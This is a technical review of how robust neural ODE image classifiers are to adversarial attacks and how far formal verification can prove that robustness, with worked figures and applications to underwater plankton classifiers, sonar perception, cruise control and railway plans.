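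The table shows accuracy under this attack for models trained on clean and noisy images. It counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the last dataset has ten categories of larger photographs from ImageNet.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Convolutional network | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 32.9% | 64.7% |
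| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| SVHN | 5 grey levels | 14.0% | 27.2% |
| ImageNet subset | 5 grey levels | 11.2% | 12.3% |

Neural ODEs were also more accurate than the convolutional network under random noise. When trained only on clean images, they scored 73.2 per cent on heavily degraded MNIST digits, against 56.4 per cent for the convolutional network. On the largest photographs, however, their advantage under attack was about one percentage point.

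In a further test, the residual network had 20 blocks with shared weights, to match a neural ODE solved in 20 steps. Under PGD with changes of up to 0.2, the neural ODE scored 11.8 per cent and the residual network 4.8 per cent. But 20 identical residual blocks are also an Euler solver, with steps of length 1 instead of 0.05, so the remaining gap may come from the neural ODE's shorter steps, which make each correction smaller, rather than from any property of continuous paths.

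Yan and colleagues also tried penalising any movement of the state between time T and time 2T. If the state has almost stopped by time T, an altered input that starts further along the same path must end nearby. This reasoning covers only changes that move the state along its own path, whereas an attacker can push it in any direction. The penalty raised accuracy in the second row of the table from 13.0 to 13.2 per cent. When the training also included attacked images, it raised accuracy under the same attack from 12.3 to 78.9 per cent.

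*On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers* (Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues, 2019) compared a ResNet, a mixed network with residual layers before the neural ODE, and a network that was almost entirely a neural ODE. On MNIST, a ten-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1 succeeded on 32 per cent of images against the ResNet, 31 per cent against the mixed network and 12 per cent against the mostly-ODE network. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.01, the rates were 81, 79 and 73 per cent. With changes of up to 0.03, the attack succeeded on practically every image for all three.

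These figures are for an accurate solver. When Carrara and colleagues loosened the solver's error tolerance, the attack's success rate against the mostly-ODE network fell from 73 to 28 per cent on CIFAR-10, while the network's error on clean images rose only from 9.1 to 11.3 per cent. They suggested that rougher computation blurs the boundaries between classes and weakens the perturbation. But the non-crossing argument is about exact paths, so it can't explain why a less exact solution would be more robust.

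### How adaptive solvers misled the attacks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) designed SONet, a neural ODE classifier intended to be stable. Its blocks use a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Without activations or damping, such a block only rotates the state, so the distance between two paths never changes.

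SONet looked excellent under PGD, and the team then tested it with two other attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack works directly on the difference between class scores, which gives it more reliable derivatives. SPSA doesn't use derivatives and instead estimates the slope by evaluating the model at random nearby points. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to about 8 grey levels. The last row shows a ResNet trained on attacked images with the TRADES method.

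| Model | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.4% | 61.6% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| ResNet with a stabilised ODE block as its first layer | 91.6% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 0% | 11.7% |
| ResNet trained with TRADES | 76.3% | 45.2% | 44.7% | 39.8% | 66.0% |

An attack that does not use gradients should be weaker than PGD, which does. It was weaker against the TRADES network but stronger against the stabilised networks, which suggests that PGD was following gradients that pointed in the wrong direction. Researchers call this gradient masking.

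The likely cause is the adaptive solver. Its step lengths depend on the input, so a small change to the image also disturbs the gradients that PGD follows. Zeqiri and colleagues found that attacks of size 0.1 on MNIST images nearly always changed the solver's steps after ordinary training, and still did so for 65 to 73 per cent of images after GAINS's certified training.

When Huang, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network with fixed-step solvers, its clean accuracy stayed above 92 per cent but its accuracy under PGD fell to zero. An ordinary neural ODE network's accuracy under PGD also fell to zero, from 42.7 per cent with an adaptive solver. However, these solvers crossed the whole time interval in one step, which with Euler's method makes the block a residual block. The test therefore doesn't show how an accurate fixed-step solver would perform.

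Yan and colleagues used fixed steps throughout, so gradient masking by adaptive steps doesn't explain their results. Neural ODEs may be somewhat more robust by nature on small images, but not enough for safety, because the ordinarily trained model in the GAINS experiments failed almost completely under the larger attacks.

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, Carrara and colleagues (2022) repeated their earlier comparison using the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attack succeeded on 99.7 per cent of MNIST images against both the ResNet and the neural ODE with an accurate solver. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on every image at every solver tolerance. With a loose tolerance, the attacker had to make changes about six times as large, but they were still tiny.

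They also found that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images recovered to about 60 per cent when they changed the tolerance after the attacker had prepared the images. The attacker in that test didn't know about the defence.

SONet's stability theorem is compatible with these failures. It guarantees that sufficiently small input changes cause small output changes, but it gives no bound on how small the input changes must be. It also requires positive damping, and damping was zero in the experiments. Even if a block preserved every distance perfectly, an image close to a class boundary would stay close to it.

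### A region that no path can leave

*FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) instead trains neural ODEs to have a property that a verifier can check, called forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if a path that enters it can never leave. To prove this, a verifier only has to check that the velocities on the set's boundary all point inwards. The proof holds however long the path runs, so the verifier doesn't need to compute a reachable tube.

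FI-ODE describes the set with a Lyapunov function V, a non-negative function of the state that never increases along any path. The states with V ≤ c then form a forward invariant set. To make one such set forward invariant, it is enough for V to decrease along paths at the boundary, where V = c.

The image classifier's state is a list of class probabilities, and every run starts with all classes equally likely. The image enters as a fixed parameter of the vector field, so different images push the same starting state towards different classes. A correction step adjusts the velocities so that the probabilities stay nonnegative and add up to 1.

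If y is the right class, the Lyapunov function is

V = 1 − (probability of y − highest probability of any other class).

V is below 1 when the correct class leads and equal to 1 when it ties for first place. The starting state is a tie, so it lies on the boundary where V equals 1. If V falls at every point of this boundary, the path moves into the region where the correct class leads and can't return to the boundary.

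The proof must also cover altered images. Let ε be the largest change to the image, L_f the limit on how fast the velocity can change with the image, and L_V the corresponding limit for V. An altered image can then change the rate at which V falls by at most εL_V L_f, so the condition on the boundary becomes

dV/dt ≤ −εL_V L_f.

FI-ODE builds its network from layers that never increase distances, so L_f = 1. With L_V = √2 and ε = 0.2, the correct class's lead must grow at a rate of at least 0.283.

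Suppose there are three classes, the first class is correct, the state is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the velocity is (0.3, −0.1, −0.2). The first class's lead over the second grows at a rate of 0.4. Under any allowed change to the image, it still grows at a rate of at least 0.117, so the condition holds at this point.

### Checking the whole boundary

During training, the program samples states and penalises the model wherever V doesn't fall fast enough. Even if the penalty is zero at all the samples, V may still fall too slowly at states between them. The verifier therefore lays a grid over the boundary, fine enough that every boundary point is close to a grid point, and proves that V falls fast enough in a neighbourhood around each grid point. If these neighbourhoods cover the boundary, V falls fast enough everywhere on it.

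The grid has about 41 million points for ten classes and probabilities in steps of 1/40. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues used Lipschitz constants to bound what happens between these points, and certified 33.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. CROWN, which gives tighter bounds, raised this to 42.3 per cent but increased the computing time from 2.8 to 240 seconds. The Lipschitz method certified no images with coarser steps of 1/20.

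The grid's size depends on the number of classes, not the number of pixels, so the method can handle colour photographs. With 100 classes, however, a grid this fine would have more than 10²⁷ points.

The team's main test was balancing a two-wheeled segway with known equations of motion, using a neural network to supply the control signal. The state has three variables, and the safe set is an ellipsoid whose shape is learned together with the controller. The proof had to hold even if each of the segway's physical constants was off by up to 2 per cent.

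| Training | Stayed in the safe set under the worst constants found | Proved for exact constants | Proved for errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.4% | No | No |
| Lyapunov, sampling near the boundary | 68.9% | Yes | No |
| Lyapunov, with attacked examples | 97.8% | Yes | No |
| Both | 100% | Yes | Yes |

The percentages come from 1,000 starting states chosen to be as difficult as possible. The proof for exact constants took 3.1 seconds, and the one that allowed for errors took 55 minutes. Both proofs hold for all future time, unlike a reachable tube, which covers a limited period. But halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of boundary points by about 4 in three dimensions and by about 2,000 in twelve, so the method would be hard to apply to the 12-variable cart-pole.

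FI-ODE's condition concerns the exact flow, and a numerical solver that takes long steps could still jump out of the region.

### Barrier functions and images nobody has tested

A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Unlike a Lyapunov function, it doesn't require the state to make constant progress toward a target. The condition dh/dt ≥ −h, for example, lets h shrink but never reach zero. If h is the correct class's lead and starts at 0.4, it is still at least 0.147 after one unit of time.

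In *Certifiably Robust Neural ODE with Learning-Based Barrier Function*, Yang and colleagues (2023) train a neural ODE classifier with barrier functions, then use a statistical method called wait-and-judge to bound how often its robustness will fail on new images.

The general idea is to finish training and then count how many examples actually determined the result. Suppose the model meets the robustness condition on all N training images, and training on just k of them would have produced the same model. The other N − k images then work like a fresh test. If the condition failed on more than a share ε of all images, a model fixed by k images would pass this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−k). Allowing for every possible choice of the k images, and for every value of k, gives

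ε = 1 − (β / (N·C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k)),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from N, and β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong.

With 1,000 images and β at one in a million, ε is 7.3 per cent if 10 images determined the model, 20 per cent if 50 did, and 76 per cent if 500 did. The last figure is worrying for deep networks, because ordinary training usually depends on nearly every image.

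Unlike a local robustness proof, the wait-and-judge bound covers images not yet collected, provided they come from the same source as the training images. But it allows some fraction of failures and doesn't identify them. It also wouldn't apply if the camera moved from clear water to murky water, since the new images would come from a different source.

### Contractive designs

A system is contractive if all its paths move closer together at an exponential rate. Over time T, the distance between two paths changes by a factor of at most e^(μT), where μ is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian, (J + Jᵀ)/2, over all the states between them. If μ is negative, the flow shrinks every perturbation.

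Checking the eigenvalues of J itself isn't enough. The system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 100x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ has both eigenvalues equal to −1, but a difference of 0.01 in x₂ becomes a difference of 0.37 in x₁ after one unit of time. The symmetric part of J has an eigenvalue of 49, and this positive value shows that differences can grow.

With a proven bound on μ, certification takes little computation. If μ = −1 and T = 1, the block multiplies the distance between any two states by at most 0.368. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5 and that lead changes by at most 2 per unit of distance in the final state. Then no change smaller than 0.68 at the block's input can alter the prediction.

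*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) encourages contraction with a training penalty on the Jacobian. For certain activation functions, it uses penalties on the weights instead, which take less computation. The paper tests the resulting classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images altered by noise and adversarial attacks. A penalty makes contraction more likely but doesn't prove it, which would require a bound on μ for every relevant state. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) comes closer to such a guarantee by looking for the smallest change to the weights that gives the model a chosen stability bound.

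Contraction also brings the classes closer together. If a block shrinks all distances equally, the last layer can restore them with larger weights, leaving the classifier no more robust than before. Contraction helps only if the block shrinks the differences caused by noise more than the differences between classes.

### Do mixed-monotone networks carry over?

In October 2026, Fingerhut and colleagues introduced mixed-monotone networks, whose outputs can be enclosed with two ordinary evaluations. With eight layers, the enclosure was on average 1.05 times as wide as the sampled range of outputs, compared with 1.26 for CROWN and 1.44 for zonotopes, and computing it was 256 times faster than running CROWN. A slower version of CROWN that optimises its bounds was tighter still, at 1.002. The new method lost its advantage in shallow networks. With two layers, its enclosure was 5.9 times as wide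 as the sampled range, compared with 1.08 for zonotopes on an ordinary network.

The experiment closest to a neural ODE used a network that predicted water tank levels one time step ahead. Fingerhut and colleagues applied it repeatedly, using each output box as the next input. The boxes stayed close to the sampled states, while zonotopes diverged on an ordinary eight-layer network. But the tank dynamics preserve order, which is the easiest case for boxes. In a flow that rotates its states, boxes still overestimate the reachable set because of the wrapping effect, even if the bounds on the vector field are perfect.

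If such a network served as the vector field of a neural ODE, training would therefore also have to penalise the width of the box at the final time. This would probably favour flows that preserve order. Published tests have used such flows only to predict numbers, so nobody has yet shown how well they classify images.

### What the proofs cost in accuracy

FI-ODE and GAINS are the two certified training methods with comparable image results. GAINS limits how much each pixel can change, while FI-ODE limits the total change across all pixels, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

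| Training | Images | Allowed change | Clean accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAINS | MNIST | 0.1 per pixel | 95.5% | 89.0% |
| FI-ODE | MNIST | 0.1 in total | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| GAINS | MNIST | 0.2 per pixel | 91.8% | 79.7% |
| FI-ODE | MNIST | 0.2 in total | 99.4% | 81.7% |
| GAINS | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 per pixel | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| FI-ODE | CIFAR-10 | 0.141 in total | 78.3% | 42.3% |

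FI-ODE's better results on MNIST were for a much easier task than GAINS's. GAINS allowed all 784 pixels to change by up to 0.1, which permits a total change (L2 distance) of up to 2.8. If both methods scale pixel values from 0 to 1, GAINS's proofs cover every change that FI-ODE's cover, along with far larger ones. On CIFAR-10, FI-ODE proved robustness against a larger set of changes than GAINS, which allowed each of the 3,072 colour values to change by only 0.001, a total of at most 0.055. FI-ODE also had much higher clean accuracy there, but it proved robustness for fewer images.

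On CIFAR-10, most of FI-ODE's loss of accuracy comes from the limit on how fast the velocity can change. Without that limit, a similar model reached 82.8 per cent on clean images, but the verifier couldn't certify any of them. That accuracy is still lower than the 87 per cent that Huang, Yu and colleagues got with ordinary neural ODE networks.

Mixed-monotone training can tighten a network's enclosure with almost no loss of accuracy when the penalty on the enclosure's width is small. On the water tanks, a small penalty reduced the width from 1.88 times the sampled range to 1.00, while the share of variation that the network explained fell only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced that share to 86.5 per cent, because the network could narrow its enclosure further only by varying its predictions less.

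## What has been verified on underwater robots, trains and cars?

Very little work on verifying neural ODEs has involved a vehicle's sensors. The closest case is a plankton classifier for an underwater robot, which a French and Norwegian team presented in July 2026. The same team has described plans for trains but no results. Researchers have verified neural ODEs in cruise-control tests that did not involve perception. They have also verified perception networks for underwater sonar, but these were ordinary networks rather than neural ODEs.

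### Telling copepods from bubbles

The Norwegian project SFI Harvest uses autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) to follow the migration of copepods, tiny crustaceans that drift in the upper ocean and that Norway harvests. The AUVs carry a particle imager, a camera for very small objects. In the AIhub interview, Sayed said that the pictures also show bubbles and other organisms that don't interest the project. Its researchers were already using convolutional networks to sort the objects. Sayed planned to replace the existing classifier with a neural ODE and then verify the neural ODE's labels.

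Sayed, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle-based Plankton Classifier*, introduce such a model for pictures from an imager called SilCam. They report using reachability analysis to prove the model robust against environmental perturbations. The abstract does not give the network's design, the type and size of the perturbations, the share of pictures proved robust or the computing time.

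The team proposes using the verifier as a filter, so that a picture goes to a marine biologist only if the verifier can't prove its label robust. Biologists already spend a lot of time correcting the labels of ordinary classifiers, so the filter would save work if most pictures passed.

Nobody knows the true label of a new picture, so the filter can only test whether the predicted label is stable. A bubble that the model stably classifies as a copepod would pass, and an organism of a kind missing from the training data might too.

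A loose enclosure would leave more pictures for a person to check. If the success rates measured on the digit classifier CNODE-S also held for plankton pictures, a biologist with 10,000 of them would have to check 200 after running NNV 2.0, or 4,200 after running TNODEV.

Plankton is a good subject for a first trial because a wrong label wastes a biologist's time or distorts a count of copepods but doesn't endanger anyone. The biologists can also check a sample of the pictures that passed and measure how many labels were wrong, which would be much harder to do safely with a pedestrian detector.

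A simpler filter would accept a label only if the network gives it a high probability. *Safety verification of AI models and other AI works at ESTAS lab* (Meyer, 2024) describes another simple filter, from the Lille laboratory where Sayed works. This one records which paths through the network are usually active for each class during training, and raises an alarm if a new picture activates different ones. Neither method proves anything, but both need far less computation than a reachability proof. To show that the proofs are worth the extra time, the team would have to compare how many wrong labels each filter catches for the same number of manual checks. The abstract mentions no such comparison.

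### When the labels steer the robot

In an earlier Norwegian project, AILARON, a classifier on board an AUV helped decide where the vehicle went. The vehicle is light enough for people to carry and can operate for about 48 hours. Its SilCam takes five pictures a second, each covering 76 cubic centimetres of water at 27.5 micrometres per pixel. The onboard computer processes them as follows:

1. It subtracts the background, which takes 0.62 seconds per picture on average.
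2. It finds the separate objects and cuts them out, which takes 0.46 seconds.
3. It classifies each object, which takes 0.02 seconds per object.
4. It counts the objects whose class has a probability above 95 per cent, and updates a three-dimensional map of plankton concentrations.

The planning software then sends the AUV back to the densest patches, allowing for how far the currents will have carried them. On a mission in the Trondheimsfjord in April 2020, the system found the most copepods at depths of 20 to 25 metres and none below 28 metres.

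AILARON's classifier is an ordinary network with five convolutional layers. Biologists labelled 7,728 images in seven classes to train and test it, and it reached 95 per cent accuracy. A wrong label matters more on this robot than in an image archive. If the classifier mistook a cloud of bubbles for copepods, the AUV could waste battery returning to a patch with no plankton.

A filter would therefore be most useful before step 4, but current verifiers are too slow for that. AILARON needs 3.85 seconds on average to process a picture. If the first three steps account for all of that time, a picture contains about 140 objects. At the speeds measured for CNODE-S on a desktop computer, verifying 140 objects would take about 5 minutes with TNODEV's fast mode and 25 minutes with NNV. AILARON's network also takes 12,288 numbers per object as input, compared with 784 for the digit classifier.

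In the AIhub interview, Sayed said that his methods still provide guarantees only before a vehicle starts operating, and that he hopes to do so during operation in the coming years. For now, that rules out an onboard filter, because proofs made before a mission can't cover pictures the AUV has yet to take. Sayed lists verification on the vehicle's hardware as future work, along with models that represent sensor noise as a random influence on the differential equation.

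### Sonar images

Cameras work poorly in dark or murky water, so underwater robots mostly rely on sonar. *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) describes a sonar project at Vanderbilt University, where NNV was developed. The project was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The Vanderbilt group worked with the defence company Northrop Grumman to verify networks that find obstacles, pipes and cables in sonar data. Johnson treats these data as images that simply take longer to acquire.

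The networks perform semantic segmentation, which means they label every pixel instead of the whole image. The example in Johnson's talk is SegNet, an ordinary network rather than a neural ODE. Its input is 100 by 512 pixels with three values each, or 153,600 numbers, almost 200 times as many as an MNIST digit. It returns 51,200 labels, one per pixel, and a complete robustness proof has to cover all of them. If the proof fails for some pixels, the verifier can still report which of the others are stable.

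The programme's website lists a 2021 Vanderbilt paper, *Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks using relaxed reachability*, which extends methods for image classifiers to segmentation. *Benchmark*, a later paper by Pal, Lee and Johnson, still describes formal verification of segmentation as largely unexplored.

Memory is one obstacle to verification. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) tested two deterministic verifiers, NNV and α,β-CROWN, on three segmentation networks, and both ran out of memory at the perturbation sizes studied. The paper instead offers a method with probabilistic guarantees. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a survey, finds that most verification tools suit classification better than segmentation or object detection, and that the uncertainty of underwater sonar adds difficulty.

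A student project at the University of Pennsylvania made the problem smaller by cutting each sonar image into tiles. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Robust Sonar Perception*, wanted a robot to follow a pipeline at a fixed distance. Their network decides whether each tile contains part of the pipeline, and a formula turns the marked tiles into an estimate of the distance. For a given perturbation size, the check has two stages:

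- Neurify, a verifier for ordinary networks, tries to prove that each tile keeps its label.
- For every tile without a proof, the program considers both labels. It calculates the distance for every combination and records the largest error.

For example, three unproved tiles give eight combinations. Some may be impossible, because one altered image might not be able to change all three labels at once. Including impossible combinations can only loosen the bound.

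At the largest perturbation the poster discusses, 100 on its scale, the average error in the distance was 17.9 per cent, or nearly 5 metres at the average distance of 26.2 metres. An operator can judge whether a 5-metre error is acceptable much more easily than whether a certain number of stable pixels is.

The result has two weaknesses. All the sonar images came from a simulator, with artificial noise added. The distance formula also weights the tiles using the sonar image, but the poster describes varying only the labels. If a perturbation also changes the weights, the real error could be larger than the calculated one.

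*ROSAR* (2024) defines two safety properties for object detectors that use side-scan sonar, which produces images of the seabed on either side of a vehicle. It uses adversarial attacks to find images on which a detector violates these properties, then retrains the detector on those images. This can make the detector more robust, but it doesn't prove that the detector satisfies the properties.

### Steering around an obstacle

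An earlier Vanderbilt study, *Case Study* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2020), examined a robot's whole control loop rather than a single network. The robot is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and has to steer around a box with one-metre sides. It must never come within two metres of the box's centre.

In the original simulation, software uses sonar to calculate the distance to the obstacle and how close the vehicle will come to it on its present course. A neural controller uses these two numbers to choose a change of heading and a speed. The team found this system too complicated to verify, so they replaced three parts of it:

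- A small network with seven hidden layers of ten neurons takes the place of the forward-looking sonar. It calculates the two numbers from the positions of the vehicle and the obstacle, so it never processes a sonar image.
- Another small network replaces the formula that converts the controller's output into commands.
- A linear model with eight state variables replaces the vehicle and its low-level controls. The team fitted it to data from the simulator.

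The verifier advances in one-second steps. In each step, it uses star sets to compute the exact outputs of the three networks, then encloses the vehicle's possible next states in a single box. Without this box, the number of sets would grow at every step.

| Situation at the start | Distance to the obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The present course already misses the obstacle | 24 m | Safe; the vehicle passes after 24 s |
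| The vehicle is heading for the middle of the obstacle | 49 m | Safe; it passes after 30 s |
| The vehicle is heading for the obstacle from close range | 17 m | Inconclusive after 11 s |
| A small early turn is enough | 31 m | Safe; it passes after 29 s |

In the inconclusive case, the enclosure overlapped the forbidden circle, but the real path may not have entered it. The team meant to vary every starting value by 0.0001 in each direction, but the paper's appendix gives one value in this scenario a range about 440 times as wide, apparently because of a missing minus sign. This may be only a misprint, but if the program used that range, it could explain the loose enclosure.

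The three proofs apply to the simplified model, whose path differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 metres on average in a validation run. The verifier doesn't add this error to its enclosures. This omission hardly matters in the last scenario, because the vehicle stays at least 12 metres from the obstacle's centre. Checking the position only once a second matters even less, because a vehicle travelling straight at 1.5 metres a second could cut only about 15 centimetres into the forbidden circle between checks.

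Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that each result extends to any situation with the same distance and closest approach, because the controller uses only those two numbers. But the vehicle's later path also depends on the eight state variables that describe its motion. A vehicle that is already turning may respond differently to the same command than one that is travelling straight.

Johnson also presents a method that checks an underwater vehicle during its mission. It uses the vehicle's observed motion to repeatedly compute boxes around the positions the vehicle could reach next, and doesn't analyse the neural networks. In the simulated examples, the vehicle has a thruster failure while following a pipeline, or has to stay inside a permitted area. The method runs quickly because the model of the vehicle is much smaller than a perception network. In the pipeline example, however, the obstacle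 positions come from the vehicle's sonar, so the method can't protect the vehicle from an obstacle that the sonar software has missed.

### Adaptive cruise control

The main automotive test of TNODEV concerns cruise control. One car follows another at a set speed of 30 metres a second, about 108 kilometres an hour, when the car in front starts to brake at 2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the gap has to stay above a safe distance of

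10 metres + 1.4 seconds × the speed of the following car.

An ordinary neural network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons controls the rear car and updates its command every 0.1 seconds. The neural ODE models how the two cars move. Its eight state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car, plus two that describe the acceleration commands. Half of the equations are plain kinematics, such as speed being the rate of change of position. A small network supplies the other half, with tanh activations in the nonlinear version and none in the linear one.

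In the TNODEV paper, Sayed and colleagues ran both versions with each of the tool's three rules for splitting the input set. The linear model gave these results:

| Splitting rule | Time | Cells analysed | Cells proved safe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4.78 min | 15 | 8 | Safe |
| Sensitivity | 2.72 min | 7 | 4 | Safe |
| Width-gradient | 120 min | 1,087 | 0 | Unknown |

The nonlinear model took longer:

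| Splitting rule | Time | Cells analysed | Cells proved safe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 20.03 min | 41 | 21 | Safe |
| Sensitivity | 29.61 min | 37 | 19 | Safe |
| Width-gradient | 120 min | 607 | 0 | Unknown |

These runs verify a controller together with a model of two cars. They don't verify perception or account for errors in measuring the gap between the cars, because the model contains no camera or radar and the cars' positions and speeds come directly from its state.

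The safety requirement is also easy to meet. In the least favourable starting position, the cars are 79 metres apart and both are travelling at 31 metres a second. If the following car ignores the lead car and keeps its speed, the gap after t seconds is 79 − t² metres. When the test ends at five seconds, the gap is 54 metres, and the required distance at that speed is 53.4 metres. A car whose radar had missed the braking car would therefore still pass, and would break the rule about 0.06 seconds later. A ten-second horizon would test the controller much better, although the enclosures would have more time to grow.

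The runs show that TNODEV can follow a neural ODE and a separate controller through 50 rounds of control. A verifier would need that ability to analyse a car that acts on a perception model's output. Sayed plans a similar analysis for the AUV, with the neural ODE for perception and the vehicle's control policy in one loop.

### Plans for trains

The laboratory in Lille specialises in guided rail vehicles and automatic metros. Sayed's doctoral summary lists rail signal recognition among the perception tasks that motivate the project. In the AIhub interview, he described a second task, detecting and classifying hazards along the line in real time.

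By April 2026, he had found labelled datasets of railway corridors, some with images and some with data from other sensors. He said verifying hazard classifiers with neural ODEs could be interesting, but he reported no trained model or proof. A robustness proof for a signal classifier would resemble those for digit classifiers, since a signal shows one of a few fixed indications. Hazard classifiers are harder to verify, because an obstacle on the track can be almost anything and the classifier first has to find it in the image.

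## What does a verified perception model say about the safety of the vehicle?

Suppose a verifier proves that a neural ODE still labels one image "copepod" when each pixel changes by up to half a grey level. The proof makes the vehicle safer only if real disturbances stay within that limit, the label is correct, images from the next mission resemble the one in the proof, and the vehicle responds correctly to a correct label. Any of these conditions can fail while the proof remains valid. The last one failed in Waymo's flooded-road recall, where the car detected the water but drove on.

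### Which changes the proof covers

An ordinary 8-bit camera stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Sayed and colleagues compared their tool with NNV 2.0 for changes of up to half a grey level, so the only picture within the limit that such a camera could store is the original. The proofs also cover fractional values, which appear when software rescales a picture.

Rain on a lens, murky water or a passing bubble can change hundreds of pixels by 50 intensity levels or more. The verifier soon fails as the change allowed in every pixel increases. TNODEV certified 1 digit in 50 when each pixel could change by one level. GAINS certified digits at 51 levels with a specially trained model, but reached only a quarter of a level on small colour photographs.

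Another option is an input set that contains only the pictures a given disturbance could produce. If x₀ is the clean picture and B(x₀) is a blurred copy, then

brightness: u = x₀ + b, with −25 ≤ b ≤ 25,

blur: u = (1 − a)x₀ + a·B(x₀), with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

Each set has one unknown instead of 784. If no pixel reaches pure black or white, a star set can represent either set exactly with a single vector.

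For brightness alone, a proof has little advantage over testing. An 8-bit camera can produce only 51 different pictures in the brightness range, and a computer can classify them all in moments. Proof becomes useful when the brightness changes and every pixel also has its own noise. With noise of one grey level, a verifier could analyse 51 boxes, one around each brightness setting. At the 17.6 seconds per image that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues measured for CNODE-S, this would take about 15 minutes for each original picture. Adding 51 levels of blur would raise the time to almost 13 hours.

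Bubbles are harder to describe because they vary in position, size and brightness. A bubble can also hide the part of an animal that identifies it, which makes the correct label uncertain.

### Stable labels that are wrong

During a mission, a verifier can show that a label is stable but not that it is right. How many stable labels are wrong depends on the classifier's accuracy in the field. Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024), in *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, trained ordinary networks on pictures from a camera in Lake Greifensee in Switzerland. Their collection had 29,499 pictures in 35 classes. They then labelled by hand up to 1,000 pictures from each of ten other days. MobileNet, a small network, scored 92 per cent on the usual test pictures and 77 per cent on the pictures from those ten days.

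Suppose a classifier with 77 per cent accuracy labels 10,000 new pictures, and a verifier proves 98 per cent of the labels stable, as NNV 2.0 did for CNODE-S. The classifier gets 2,300 labels wrong. If a biologist checks only the 200 pictures whose labels were not proved stable, at least 2,100 of the 9,800 accepted labels are wrong, or 21 per cent.

The lake study also tested the simplest alternative, rejecting any label the network gives with low confidence. The table shows results for the ten days. Precision is the share of pictures with a given label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of a class the network finds. Both are averages over the classes.

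| Confidence required | Pictures classified | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 85% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 92% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 46% | 98% | 56% |

The verification filter that Sayed and colleagues propose for plankton pictures would have to improve on these figures.

### The same camera on another day

The Swiss team kept conditions as constant as they could. All the pictures came from the same camera at the same depth and station, and the ten test days fell within the two-year period that the training pictures covered. The drop should be larger for a robot that travels to new waters or carries a new camera.

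The team first checked whether a different mix of species explained the lower accuracy. If only the mix changes, the network should recognise each class as often as before, and its new accuracy should be

expected accuracy = the sum, over all classes, of (new share of the class × old recall for the class).

For example, suppose a network correctly classifies 95 per cent of the pictures in one class and 75 per cent in another. If the first class makes up 85 per cent of the pictures, the network's accuracy is 92 per cent. If the classes become equally common, accuracy should fall to 85 per cent. A measured accuracy of 77 per cent would mean that the pictures in at least one class also looked different.

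In the lake, measured accuracy was consistently lower than expected, so changes in appearance caused most of the drop. Blurred and cropped pictures were about equally common in both sets, and no single image feature explained the difference. Recognition of *Eudiaptomus*, an adult copepod, became clearly worse, while recognition of nauplii, the larvae of crustaceans such as copepods, hardly changed.

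The best model combined three large vision transformers and averaged their predictions over rotated copies of each picture. It scored 83 per cent on the ten days, but the team had used those days to choose the model, so accuracy on new days could be lower.

Each proof covers only one picture and its slight variations, but the share of test pictures with a proof can be used to estimate how many other pictures the verifier would certify. If it certifies 49 of 50 randomly chosen pictures, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would certify at least 91 per cent of all pictures from the same source. The estimate no longer holds once the pictures change, as they did in the lake.

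Verifying each new picture as it arrives would solve the coverage problem. It would not reveal whether the label is right.

### The gap in scale

The largest neural ODE classifier in the NNVODE experiments, CNODE-L, classifies MNIST digits of 784 pixel values, and analysing it takes 29 minutes per image. GAINS and FI-ODE certified models for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 colour values. Object detectors in the widely used YOLO family typically take 640 by 640 pixel colour pictures, which have 1,228,800 values, 400 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture and almost 1,600 times as many as an MNIST digit.

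A detector's output is also harder to specify. The detector proposes thousands of boxes around possible objects and then discards most of them. A safety property has to define how closely a box must match a pedestrian, and the proof has to cover the discarding step.

Verifiers for ordinary networks have been tried on much larger models. In 2022 the VNN-COMP contest added VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs. The VGG-16 tasks ranged from letting one pixel change to letting all of them change. The number of inputs that can change often affects the difficulty of a proof more than the number of weights does, so a large network may be easier to verify when one pixel can change than a small network when every pixel can.

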